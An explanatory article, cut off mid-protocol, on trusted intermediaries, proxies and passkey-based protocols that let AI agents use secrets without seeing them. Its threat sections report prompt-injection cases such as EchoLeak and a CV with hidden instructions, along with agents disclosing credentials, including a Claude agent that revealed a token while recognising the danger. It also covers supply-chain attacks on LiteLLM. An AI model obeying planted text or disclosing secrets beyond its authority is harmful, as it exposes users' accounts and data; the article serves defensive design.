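# Trusted intermediaries that run sensitive computations for AI agents and return only limited outputs

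## What is a trusted intermediary for an AI agent?

A trusted intermediary is a component that sits between an AI agent and secrets or private data. It does the sensitive part of a task and gives the agent only a limited output, such as a short answer or a record that the work took place. An AI agent here means a language model and the software that runs it, which together plan and carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. People use agents to book, pay and apply for things, and much of that work involves passwords or personal records that the agent doesn't need to read.

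Suppose a tenant has asked an AI agent to apply for a flat, and the letting agency accepts only applicants who earn at least 3,600 euros a month. Giving the agent the tenant's bank login or a folder of statements would be simplest, but it would also reveal where the tenant shops, which doctor they pay and how much they owe, none of which the agency asked about. If an intermediary checks the records instead, the agent receives the words "condition met" without seeing the records.

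### The path of one request

The tenant first permits the intermediary to compare the tenant's monthly income with 3,600 euros, once, for this letting agency. The agent then sends the intermediary a request that names the operation, the threshold and the recipient. The request identifies the bank records by an opaque reference, an unguessable name that the agent can pass on but cannot use to retrieve the records. The intermediary checks the request against the permission. If they match, it fetches recent transactions from the data store, picks out the salary payments, calculates a monthly income and compares it with the threshold.

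The figure and the transactions stay inside the intermediary, which returns only "condition met" and a receipt. A receipt is a record, usually signed, that a stated operation took place, and it leaves out the private data the operation used. The agent forwards the result and the receipt to the letting agency, which is the outside service in this example, and the agency checks the signature.

If the permission has lapsed or the bank does not respond, the agent gets a failure code from a fixed list, such as "not authorised" or "records unavailable". A fixed code is safer than a free-text error message, which could easily quote the line of the bank statement that caused the error. "Condition not met" is the result of a completed check, not a failure code.

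Researchers use various names for these roles. In *SUDP*, a protocol for delegating the use of secrets, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call the agent the requester, the user the authorizer and the intermediary the custodian. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker, an intermediary that runs as ordinary software in a separate process or on a separate machine from the agent. The agent states what it wants done, and only the broker carries it out. An intermediary can also run in an enclave, which the hardware isolates from whoever operates the computer.

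### Why the agent counts as untrusted

An agent can leak a secret without anyone attacking it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case in which an engineer asked a coding agent to examine some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the agent to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for the company's human resources system. The agent read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an external AI service. When it found a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which included more passwords.

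Private data can also leak by accident. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* attributes the leak to a missing feature in GitHub's command-line interface. Agents could not use it to attach images to code changes in private repositories, so they put the images in public repositories, where reviewers and everyone else could see them.

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow their instructions. The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. The advertisement for the tenant's flat could contain similar instructions for the agent to send the applicant's bank statements to another address. Developers try to detect such text, or train models to give it less weight. Britain's National Cyber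 Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. An agent decides what to do next partly from the documents it processes, whereas ordinary software keeps its program code separate from them.

The attacks work in practice. In 2025 an exploit called EchoLeak could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data through a single malicious email, without any action by the user (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent.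 Both models have since had successors, so the exact figures will be out of date. But even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who planted text in a thousand web pages could expect about five successes, if each page counted as an independent attempt.

Even an agent that makes no mistakes and resists every prompt injection sends what it reads to the company that runs its model. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes a five-month test in which the security firm Dragos put unique fake credentials into nearly two million prompts and watched for their use. Data from at least three AI providers leaked. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake Amazon cloud keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them.

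*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests by Okta, an identity management company, of how agents handle credentials. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on different language models. One agent had only to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, but it typed its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys (strings that let a program use a service) and a GitHub token. That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how better-guarded models would behave.

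The tests with Anthropic's Claude models are more informative. An agent running on Sonnet 4.5, told to act as an IT helpdesk administrator, fetched a Wi-Fi password from the computer's password store and sent it over the messaging app Telegram. A test with Sonnet 4.6 assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. The attacker asked the agent to display an access token in a window on the user's computer and, as a safety precaution, to keep it out of the chat. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its memory of displaying the token, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted a screenshot showing the token in the chat. In another test, the agent gave away a token for a Gmail account and only then warned that the user should revoke it.

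These are single demonstrations without success rates, and in the screenshot case the attacker already controlled the account the user normally used to give the agent orders. Okta also has a commercial interest here. Still, the Gmail case shows that a model can recognise a disclosure as dangerous and make it anyway. The case for Kirk and Daly's remedy doesn't depend on statistics, because an agent cannot expose a secret it was never given.

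### The confused deputy

Security engineers call part of this problem the confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

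The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using a capability, a token that both names a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must then supply the permission as well as the name.

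An agent that holds the tenant's bank login and reads a stranger's web page can be tricked into misusing its authority, as the compiler was. Moving the login into an intermediary helps, but the intermediary also has authority and can become a confused deputy itself. For example, hidden text in the advertisement might steer the agent into requesting an income check for a fraudster. An intermediary that checks only who is asking will run the check, because the request does come from the tenant's agent.

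For this reason, Yu and colleagues treat agents' use of secrets as a confused-deputy problem with the added condition that the agent must never gain reusable authority, meaning the ability to cause more than one operation. Their protocol ties each authorisation to one specific operation. The tenant's permission similarly names the threshold and the letting agency, so a request on behalf of anyone else does not match it.

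### Three different jobs

To check the tenant's income, the intermediary must first log in to the bank with a password or key. It stores this secret and adds it to the outgoing request, out of the agent's sight. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one such product, Corvic Security Vault, in which the agent's code named a connection and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. The test was run in the authors' own account, and according to the paper, the remaining risk lies in matters such as which actions the agent may request. Hiding the password also doesn't keep the tenant's bank records private if the intermediary then returns the full statement to the agent.

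Acting on private data means using it without showing it to the agent. If the letting agency needs an account number to return the deposit, the intermediary can write the number into the agency's form and give the AI agent a receipt. The agency is meant to learn the number. The main danger is that the intermediary sends the data to the wrong recipient.

The income check itself is the third job, computing an answer from private data. It differs from the other two because its output reveals information about that data. From "condition met", both the agent and the agency learn that the tenant earns 3,600 euros or more, and no engineering can remove that from the answer. The tenant has to decide to release it, a step known as declassification, and the intermediary can then limit the release to what the tenant chose. It must also limit repeated questions, since a series with different thresholds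 would narrow down the tenant's income.

### Limited outputs and reply filters

A different approach lets the agent read the bank statements and filters anything private out of its final reply. By the time the filter runs, the statements are already in the agent's context (the text the model is working from), on the servers of the company that runs the model, and perhaps in the agent's long-term memory. Private data can also leave by routes other than the reply. In Okta's test, the credentials left through a web form, which a filter on the chat would not have examined. SC Media makes the same complaint about guardrails built into the model, because once an agent holds a long-lived credential, its owner depends on the model to decide correctly at every request.

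Filtering an agent's output is also harder than checking an intermediary's. A filter must recognise the tenant's income whether it appears as a number, in words, in another currency or as "a fifth above the threshold", while an intermediary only has to check that its output is on a short list of permitted replies. Filters are still useful when the agent must read private text to do its work, such as drafting a reply to a personal letter, but the agent has already read the text by the time the filter acts.

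### Where the idea comes from

People used trusted third parties long before computers. A trusted third party is someone two parties rely on because they will not rely on each other, such as a notary or an escrow agent who holds the money until the goods arrive. If a letting agency does not want to take a tenant's word about their finances, and the tenant does not want to hand over bank statements, a letter from an accountant would satisfy both. Both sides must trust the accountant, just as both sides must trust an AI agent's intermediary.

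*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is an early computer science source on this subject. It asks how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson's untrusted party was the program, whereas here it is the agent outside the computation, but his list of leaks applies to both. One leak was the bill, which the owner has to receive, because a dishonest program could encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson noted that restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reaching zero would take far more. Restricting an intermediary's replies has a similar effect. A reply chosen from a list of eight carries at most three bits (2³ = 8), not counting anything its timing reveals.

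Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described something very close to a trusted intermediary. A "protected subsystem" is a collection of programs and data. Only those programs can access the data directly, and outsiders can call them only at fixed entry points. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested using one to release only the average of the data in a file, or salary statistics without individual salaries. They noted that people might infer protected information from such statistics, but left that problem to others.

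The same paper sets out eight design principles, several of which apply directly to the income check. Economy of mechanism means keeping the intermediary small enough to inspect line by line. Fail-safe defaults mean that it refuses anything the tenant has not expressly allowed. Complete mediation means that it checks every access afresh, so a permission stops working once the tenant withdraws it. Under least privilege, a program that reads salary payments should not be able to transfer money.

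Databases have long offered a working version of a trusted intermediary. Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* describes procedures, small programs stored in the database, that run with their owner's rights no matter who calls them. An administrator can let a user run such a procedure without letting them read the underlying tables. An income check could be a procedure that reads the salary table and returns yes or no.

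These procedures can also become confused deputies. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes an attack on their equivalent in PostgreSQL, another database system. If a function refers to a table or helper function by its bare name, a malicious user may be able to create an object with the same name in a place that the database searches first. The function then uses that object with the function owner's full rights. PostgreSQL's documentation advises developers to exclude from the search any place where untrusted users can write.

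## Which attackers are considered, and who must be trusted?

An attacker can defeat a trusted intermediary in two ways, which Yu and colleagues call extraction and misuse. Extraction is obtaining the secret itself, such as the tenant's bank login. Misuse is getting the intermediary to do something the tenant never authorised, such as running an income check for a fraudster. What an attacker can achieve depends on what they see and control, and no design protects against every attacker.

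Three designs and one survey define their attackers precisely enough to compare. SUDP, by Yu and colleagues, is a protocol for delegating the use of secrets. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps private data outside the agent's software and checks each action before it takes effect. GAAP, described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), tracks private data through an agent's plan and blocks disclosures the user has not permitted. The survey, by Forough and colleagues, covers enclaves.

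### The attackers one by one

The three software designs mainly defend against a hijacked agent. Ma and Schmid consider a mild case, in which planted text steers an otherwise honest agent, and a severe case, in which the attacker controls all of the agent's software. In the severe case, the attacker can invent requests, change the recipient after approval, reuse an old approval or guess opaque references. The agent then sees whatever the tenant types, the reference to the bank records and the reply "condition met", but not the records. Yu and colleagues treat every component that the model's output can influence as part of the agent, including its memory and the software that schedules its tool calls. An intermediary therefore has to run outside all of these components to offer any protection.

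A network attacker can read, change, drop, replay and reorder messages between the tenant's phone, the agent and the intermediary. Encryption protects against most of this, but some networks contain a proxy that decrypts traffic to inspect it. In SUDP, such a proxy could read the tenant's approval, which carries a key that unlocks the stored secrets. Yu and colleagues therefore require encryption all the way from the tenant's device to the intermediary.

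Someone who steals a backup of the intermediary's disk gets whatever the intermediary has stored on it. Encrypting the disk helps only if the key is kept elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues give no credit to a design whose key is in the stolen data.

An attack that reads the intermediary's memory while it works is more powerful, because the intermediary must decrypt the bank password to use it. Yu and colleagues concede that no protocol can prevent this. They suggest erasing secrets immediately after use and running the intermediary in an enclave. They rated eleven approaches, including their own, and gave none a full mark for protecting working memory. SUDP and one other received a partial mark because their designs alone do not provide this protection.

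The operator of the machine might be a cloud company or one of its administrators. According to Forough and colleagues, a dishonest operator can read and alter unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and decide when programs run. Enclaves exist mainly to stop this attacker, but the operator can still refuse to run the intermediary, which stops the tenant's application. Another customer on the same machine has less power but may still learn something from side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing.

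Stanley and colleagues treat the company that runs the agent's language model as an outside party, because it receives whatever the agent reads. The company may see private data only with the user's permission, but it still learns the wording and timing of the user's prompts. A tenant who types "I earn 3,900 euros, please apply" has already disclosed their income, so GAAP's users are supposed to write "use my income" instead.

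Outside services can be hostile too. The letting agency or a property website can plant instructions in its replies or send back data it received earlier. If the tenant once gave the agency a passport number, the agency might include it in a viewing confirmation, which the tenant's AI agent might then forward to a friend. GAAP keeps a log of past disclosures to catch such cases. No design controls what the agency does with an answer after receiving it.

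### Which designs cover which attackers

In the table below, "not covered" usually means that the designers chose to trust the component, and "not considered" usually means that they left the attacker out.

| Attacker | SUDP | SecureClaw | GAAP | Enclaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Covered | Covered | Covers disclosure of data, not other harmful actions | Not covered |
| Network attacker | Covered | Not considered | Not considered | Partly, through authenticated, encrypted channels |
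| Thief of stored data | Covered | Not covered | Not considered | Partly, while the data stay inside the enclave's protection |
| Reader of working memory | Only with an enclave | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, apart from side channels |
| Dishonest machine operator | Only with an enclave | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, apart from refusal to run the program |
| Curious model provider | Covered for stored secrets | Sees short summaries of private data | Covered, apart from prompts and their timing | Only if the model also runs in an enclave |
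| Malicious outside service | Not considered | Partly, by limiting where data may go | Covered, up to what the user permits | Not covered |

SecureClaw and GAAP restrain the agent but trust the machine they run on. An enclave largely protects the computation from the machine's operator, but it does not restrain the agent. A tenant who runs the intermediary on their own laptop is also its operator and may not need an enclave. If a company hosts the intermediary, the tenant needs both kinds of protection or has to trust the company.

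### Four shared assumptions

Every route to the private data has to pass through the intermediary. If the tenant has left a downloaded bank statement on the laptop, an agent with access to the laptop's files can read it without the intermediary detecting it. A browser that is still logged in to the bank creates the same problem. Ma and Schmid regard false assurance as the main risk of deploying their system, and recommend keeping an explicit inventory of every interface through which an agent can act. Such an inventory is easier to keep for an assistant with a fixed set of tools, the kind Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for, than for a coding agent that writes its own scripts.

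Someone must also label the private fields correctly. Suppose the agency asks to see the salary payments themselves, and the intermediary removes the private fields before returning them. If nobody marked the payment's free-text reference as private, the agent receives it, and it might read "statutory sick pay". A wrong label can be as harmful as a missing one. Stanley and colleagues describe a social security number stored as a date of birth, which makes the system check the wrong permission.

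Ma and Schmid measured the effect of missing labels on AgentLeak, a set of tasks that tests whether agents leak private data. When they randomly left private fields unmarked at a rate of 1 per cent, private values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked tasks (3.6 per cent). At a rate of 20 per cent, they leaked in 85 (17 per cent). Marking up to a fifth of the harmless fields as private caused no leaks and hardly affected how many tasks the agent completed, so marking a field when in doubt makes sense. An automatic detector found 99.2 per cent of the private fields but missed at least one in 117 of 996 tasks. An intermediary that returns only "condition met" is much less exposed to such errors, because no field of the record reaches the agent.

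Each request needs one unambiguous encoding, so that the tenant's phone and the intermediary interpret its bytes the same way. If the request contains the threshold "3.600", a phone with German settings shows three thousand six hundred, but an intermediary with English settings reads three point six. Almost any income passes that lower threshold, so the agency receives a signed but worthless "condition met". An attacker could exploit the same weakness by naming two recipients in one request, if the phone displays the first and the intermediary uses the last.

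The tenant's signature stays valid in both cases because the bytes it covers have not changed. Yu and colleagues point out that stronger cryptography does not help here. Ma and Schmid add that the encoding must include everything that could change the outcome, such as the version of any document the request refers to. Otherwise someone could replace the bank records after the tenant approves the check.

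The screen where the tenant approves a request must show what will happen. Yu and colleagues require the display to be complete, to be the same for identical requests, and to come from software the agent cannot influence. Their protocol allows standing permissions with no limit on the number of uses, which suit low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. If the screen didn't show that a permission had no use limit, the tenant would believe they had approved a single income check. The agent could repeat the check every month until the permission expired and find out when the tenant's income fell.

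### When a trusted part fails

SecureClaw's intermediary has four trusted parts, and Ma and Schmid describe what an attacker gains by taking over each one. The gateway reads private data and gives the agent references to it. An attacker who controls the gateway can disclose the bank records directly and can also distort requests before they reach the approval stage. Taking over the data store exposes the records it holds. If the attacker can also alter its entries, the tenant's reference might point to somebody else's salary.

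The policy engine compares each request with the rules. An attacker who controls the engine can approve an income check for a fraudster. The executor is the only part that can carry out actions on outside services, so an attacker who controls it can ignore the approvals and read any private data that an action requires.

This division limits the damage only if the parts are really separate. Ma and Schmid ran all four on one workstation for their experiments, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but anyone who took over the workstation would probably have controlled all four. They also describe an optional policy engine that uses two evaluators so that neither alone can see a request's private details. This improves privacy but weakens security, since one dishonest evaluator is enough to undermine the approvals.

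### Many secrets in one place

An intermediary that serves thousands of tenants may hold thousands of bank logins, so a thief has to break into only one system to get them. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and AI models, shows how serious this risk is. Organisations use it to store their API keys for all the AI companies they deal with, which makes it a broker for those keys.

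According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), two malicious versions of the software appeared on 24 March 2026 and stayed available for about 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in that attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a different flaw in April, within 36 hours of its disclosure. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* locates it in the code that verifies API keys, which controls access to the gateway.

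The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces a second malicious release, in October, to a configuration file containing a master key that went into a public repository in May. The team flagged the key for revocation but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and later obtained the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM had just relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to trigger the malicious release and another to approve it. About 49,000 downloads followed in under two hours. The malware queried the database table where the gateway stores its keys.

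The usual reply to this objection is that a small, fixed program is easier to check than a language model. Yu and colleagues wrote their intermediary in about 4,500 lines of code. A reviewer can read all of that, whereas nobody can inspect a model's parameters and predict how it will react to every web page. Two bugs that the security firm Check Point found in LiteLLM, described in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, give this reply some support. One let users with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let any user redirect the gateway's requests, including keys, to their own server. Both were familiar types of error with established remedies, and LiteLLM fixed them, whereas developers have no comparable patch for prompt injection.

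But LiteLLM is a far bigger program than Yu and colleagues' intermediary, and reviewing code does not protect the process that releases it. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that in October its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. Attestation might not have helped either. Forough and colleagues note that code with a backdoor added before the hardware measures it will still attest correctly. A user who accepted only a particular older version would have been safe until the next update. Yu and colleagues leave supply-chain attacks and leaks through logs outside the properties they prove. LiteLLM also had a leak through logs in March 2026, when a bug copied API keys in plain text into records that some administrators could read.

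Scattering secrets among many agents isn't safe either. The October malware also looked for saved browser logins, cloud credentials and the login files of coding agents on any computer where someone had installed it. It could have reached a bank login saved in the tenant's browser. Concentrating secrets changes how much a thief gets from one break-in, and the amount depends on the design. An intermediary on the tenant's own phone might hold a single login. A hosted service can store its secrets so that only each tenant's device can unlock them, which makes a copied database useless by itself. If the service keeps the decryption keys with the data, one break-in can expose every customer's secrets.

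### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

None of these designs guarantees that a permitted action is the one the user wanted. When Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. In all four, the agent took an action the rules allowed, but with the wrong person or object. The design by Stanley and colleagues guarantees only confidentiality, so a planted instruction can still change what the agent does as long as the agent sends no private data where the user has not allowed it. In SUDP, a dangerous request goes ahead if the screen shows it correctly and the user approves it.

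Suppose the letting agency is advertising two flats, and hidden text in one advert steers the agent into applying for the worse one. The agency and the threshold still match the tenant's permission, the bank records are genuine, and "condition met" is true. The tenant could prevent this by naming the flat in the permission as well as the agency. But the tenant has to think of each such condition in advance and then check it on the screen, and someone who has approved forty requests that week probably won't read the next one closely. Yu and colleagues leave open how burdensome approvals are under realistic workloads.

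## How can an agent use a password or key it never receives?

The agent can send its requests through a credential-injecting proxy, a program that adds the password or key after the request has left the agent. Suppose the tenant's agent is booking a viewing through a property website that requires the tenant's API key with every request. The agent writes the booking request with meaningless placeholder text where the key should go. The proxy intercepts the request and checks that it is going to the property website. It then replaces the placeholder with the real key, forwards the request and passes the website's response back to the agent.

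The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. Otherwise the agent could read the key from the proxy's files or memory. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolation, puts the proxy on the host computer. For each request, this proxy checks whether the destination is a service listed in the sandbox's configuration, and selects which header (a labelled line at the top of a request) to write and its value. It overwrites any authentication header the agent supplied.

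Most of the protection comes from checking the destination. A proxy that filled in the placeholder on every request would send the key to an attacker's server as well as to the property website. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, a developer therefore registers each key with the domains it can be sent to, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic also offers an "unrestricted" setting, which fills in the key on requests to any host that the agent's network policy allows, so combining it with open internet access removes the protection.

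Where the service inserts the key also affects whether the key can leak. Anthropic lets developers choose whether the service may insert it in a request's headers or in its body. If the body is allowed, a hijacked agent could write the placeholder into a public comment on a permitted website. The service would replace the placeholder with the real key, and the website would publish it. Letting the service insert the key only in headers prevents this. Even then, a website that repeats a request's headers in its reply could return the key to the agent, unless the service removes it from the reply.

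### Moving tokens out of the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier version of the service that ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. To steal the tokens, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that made Claude read its own environment variables. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to them. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with limited access, so it moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

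Some tools connect to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. A vault stores the credentials for these tools. Claude makes each call through a proxy, which receives a token identifying the session, fetches the matching credential, and calls the service.

Git, the program developers use to track versions of code, works differently. During setup, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and configure Git's connection to the repository. The agent can then upload and download changes without handling the token. But Git can store such a token in plain text in a configuration file beside the code, where a hijacked agent could find it, and Anthropic's article does not explain how the service prevents this.

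### Filling in a login form

A proxy suits APIs, but many websites offer only a login form designed for people. The password manager 1Password has built an intermediary for these sites. The first version, a beta for Claude, appeared in July 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials*, 2026). On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the intermediary to other companies' agents. According to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot were to get it within days, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards.

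When the agent reaches a login form, it proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. 1Password shows the user which login the agent is requesting and why, and the user approves or refuses on their own device. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form itself.

The password is briefly on the page, where an agent that controls the browser could read it. 1Password says that in the Claude version, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude resumes. 1Password also fills in a login only on a website that matches the saved address, so it won't enter a bank password on a fake bank page. Claude learns the name of the saved login, the username, the website's address and whether the login worked.

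This method relies partly on the agent's software, which has to stop reading the page at the right moment. 1Password checks that the software comes from Anthropic when the user first connects it to 1Password, then trusts it to describe its sessions accurately. A credential-injecting proxy doesn't rely on the agent's software in this way, because the key never enters the sandbox.

The Claude version asks for approval in every new session. It discards the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most. Mynavi News notes that with 1Password for Agents, how often the user is asked for approval depends on the agent.

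### Giving the agent a short-lived token

The designs from Docker, Anthropic and 1Password are all meant to keep the credential away from the agent completely. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) prefers to give the agent a temporary credential. CB4A is an internet draft from March 2026, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing, and its stated expiry date is 30 September 2026.

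The draft describes three models:

- In Model A, a proxy adds the credential to each request, and the agent never holds anything that the service would accept.
- In Model B, the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a token with narrow permissions, which expires within seconds or minutes. The agent calls the service directly with this token.
- In Model C, the broker hands over the long-lived credential and schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the credential stays valid indefinitely.

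Hartman recommends Model B wherever the service can issue such tokens, as GitHub and the large cloud providers do. A Model B broker only has to issue the token, while a proxy has to handle each service's request format and relay every request, which adds delay. If the proxy fails, every agent that depends on it loses access.

The drawback is that the agent holds a working credential. The draft's example is a token that lasts 60 seconds and allows posting to one channel of the messaging service Slack. A program that sends ten requests a second could post 600 messages in that time, if Slack allowed it. An attacker could also copy the token and use it from another computer. To prevent this, Hartman requires a standard called DPoP, which ties the token to a pair of cryptographic keys that the agent generates. The agent signs each request with its private key, and a stolen token is useless without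 that key. But the private key is also in the agent's memory, and Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who steals both can get around this protection.

Model B also makes it harder to stop an agent from going around the broker. Hartman wants network rules to make agents use the broker, because a hijacked agent won't use it voluntarily. He suggests blocking direct connections between agents and services, but Model B needs those connections. He also suggests a filter that lets a request through only if it carries a valid token from the broker, which fits Model B better.

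The draft splits the broker into one part that approves requests without access to credentials and another that holds the credentials but makes no decisions. It also keeps the agent's stated reason for a request out of the automatic decision, since a hijacked agent could make up a convincing one. Hartman concludes that this removes all risk from invented reasons. That seems too optimistic, because riskier requests go to a human approver who sees the agent's reason.

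### A test of one credential vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a test of Corvic Security Vault, which works like a credential-injecting proxy. Researchers searched for a hidden key from inside a sandbox. All five authors work for Corvic, which sells the vault, so they had an interest in a good result.

Two experiments on 27 September 2026 each had access to one outside service. Their scripts made 16 checks in total, and the expected result of each check was set in advance. In the GitHub experiment, the code retrieved the logged-in user's details without supplying a credential, so the vault must have added the key.

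In the two experiments, the authors looked for credentials in places where a hijacked agent might look. They found none in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request headers visible to the code. They also sent requests to echo services, websites that send back whatever they receive, and got no credentials back. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, even while the GitHub connection was active.

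All 16 checks gave the expected result, but a configuration error weakens part of the evidence. The other experiment used FRED, an economic data service that expects its key in the web address. The vault was set to put the key in a header instead, and FRED replied that the key was missing. The paper reports this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, and it doesn't count against the 16. However, this experiment never showed the vault adding a key successfully. If the vault added no key anywhere, the key's absence from the echo services proves little. The GitHub experiment is better evidence that the vault withholds a working key from other websites, but it tried only two echo services and one unrelated API.

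Scripts did all the searching in these experiments, so nobody tried to hijack a model. The experiments also left out permitted websites that turn malicious or redirect requests to another address. The authors used their own judgement to rate eight threats, with and without the vault, on a scale up to 25. With the vault, the rating fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for connections with excessive permissions.

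### What hiding the key leaves open

Excessive permissions are still dangerous when the agent never sees the key, because the proxy adds the key to harmful and harmless requests alike. If the tenant's key for the property website can also cancel viewings, a hijacked agent can cancel them all. Hiding the key mainly limits how long an attack lasts. An attacker who copies the key can use it from anywhere until somebody revokes it, while one without it has to work through the agent and loses access when the agent stops.

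A browser that is logged in to a website gives the agent similar power. After 1Password has logged the agent in to the tenant's bank, the bank accepts the browser's requests as the tenant's until the session ends, which would defeat the purpose of the income check. 1Password lists the agent's access after login among the risks it accepts, and relies on the agent maker's safeguards to control how the agent uses it. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* gives the examples of an agent that orders the wrong product and one that books a holiday the user can't cancel.

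Permitted requests can also produce new credentials. Many services let a logged-in user create more access tokens, and they return each new token in the reply. An agent that makes this request through a proxy gets a working credential, even though the proxy never reveals the original. To prevent this, an intermediary must control which operations it carries out as well as where it sends the key.

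### The Agent Secret Use problem

SUDP, the protocol by Yu and colleagues, makes the user approve an operation before the intermediary can unlock the key for it. It is meant to solve the Agent Secret Use problem, which is how to let an untrusted agent cause operations that the user has authorised without giving it reusable authority. Reusable authority is the power to cause more than one operation. It can come from "authority-bearing material", meaning a password, token or signing key that lets its holder act at a service in the user's name, or from anything derived from that material that the service accepts. A Model B token therefore carries reusable authority if the service accepts it twice, however soon it expires.

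Yu and colleagues set out seven security properties. A solution must have these four, even if the attacker controls both the agent and the network:

- Authorization verifiability: every operation traces back to an approval by the user.
- Operation binding: an approval for one operation cannot serve for a different one.
- Use boundedness: operations stay within the limits the user approved, such as one payment within five minutes.
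- Confidentiality under requester compromise: an attacker who takes over the agent does not obtain the secret.

Three more properties deal with attackers who reach the intermediary itself:

- Confidentiality under storage breach: a copy of the intermediary's disk does not reveal the secret.
- Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise: reading the intermediary's memory while it works does not reveal the secret.
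- Rotation forward secrecy: a secret stolen in one period between key changes does not expose the secrets of any other period.

### Setup: locking the secrets with the user's passkey

During setup, the intermediary generates a random key K and encrypts all the user's stored secrets with it. It then encrypts K with a second key, W, which only the user's passkey can reproduce. A passkey is a cryptographic credential on a phone, computer or security key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The passkey's private signing key never leaves the device.

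Some passkeys can also evaluate a pseudorandom function (PRF), which turns an input into a value that nobody can predict without a key inside the device. The passkey applies this function to a random number η, called a salt, and the user's device derives W from the result:

y = PRF(η)

W = KDF(y, η, label)

A key-derivation function (KDF) is a standard way to turn a secret value into an encryption key. The label identifies the passkey and the version of the store. The device sends W to the intermediary, which encrypts K with it, then erases W and the unencrypted K. The disk now holds the encrypted secrets, the encrypted K and the salt. A thief who copies all three still needs the passkey to reproduce W.

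A user can register several passkeys, and the intermediary encrypts K separately for each. If the user loses them all, the stored secrets are lost too. Yu and colleagues recommend registering a spare passkey for recovery. They reject having the intermediary hold a master key, because a thief could steal that key along with the disk.

### Grant: approving one payment

Suppose the tenant's agent has to pay the letting agency a holding deposit of 500 euros. The intermediary stores a key for the bank's payment API. The agent makes its normal API call, with an opaque reference in place of the key, and the intermediary turns the call into a standard description of the operation, o:

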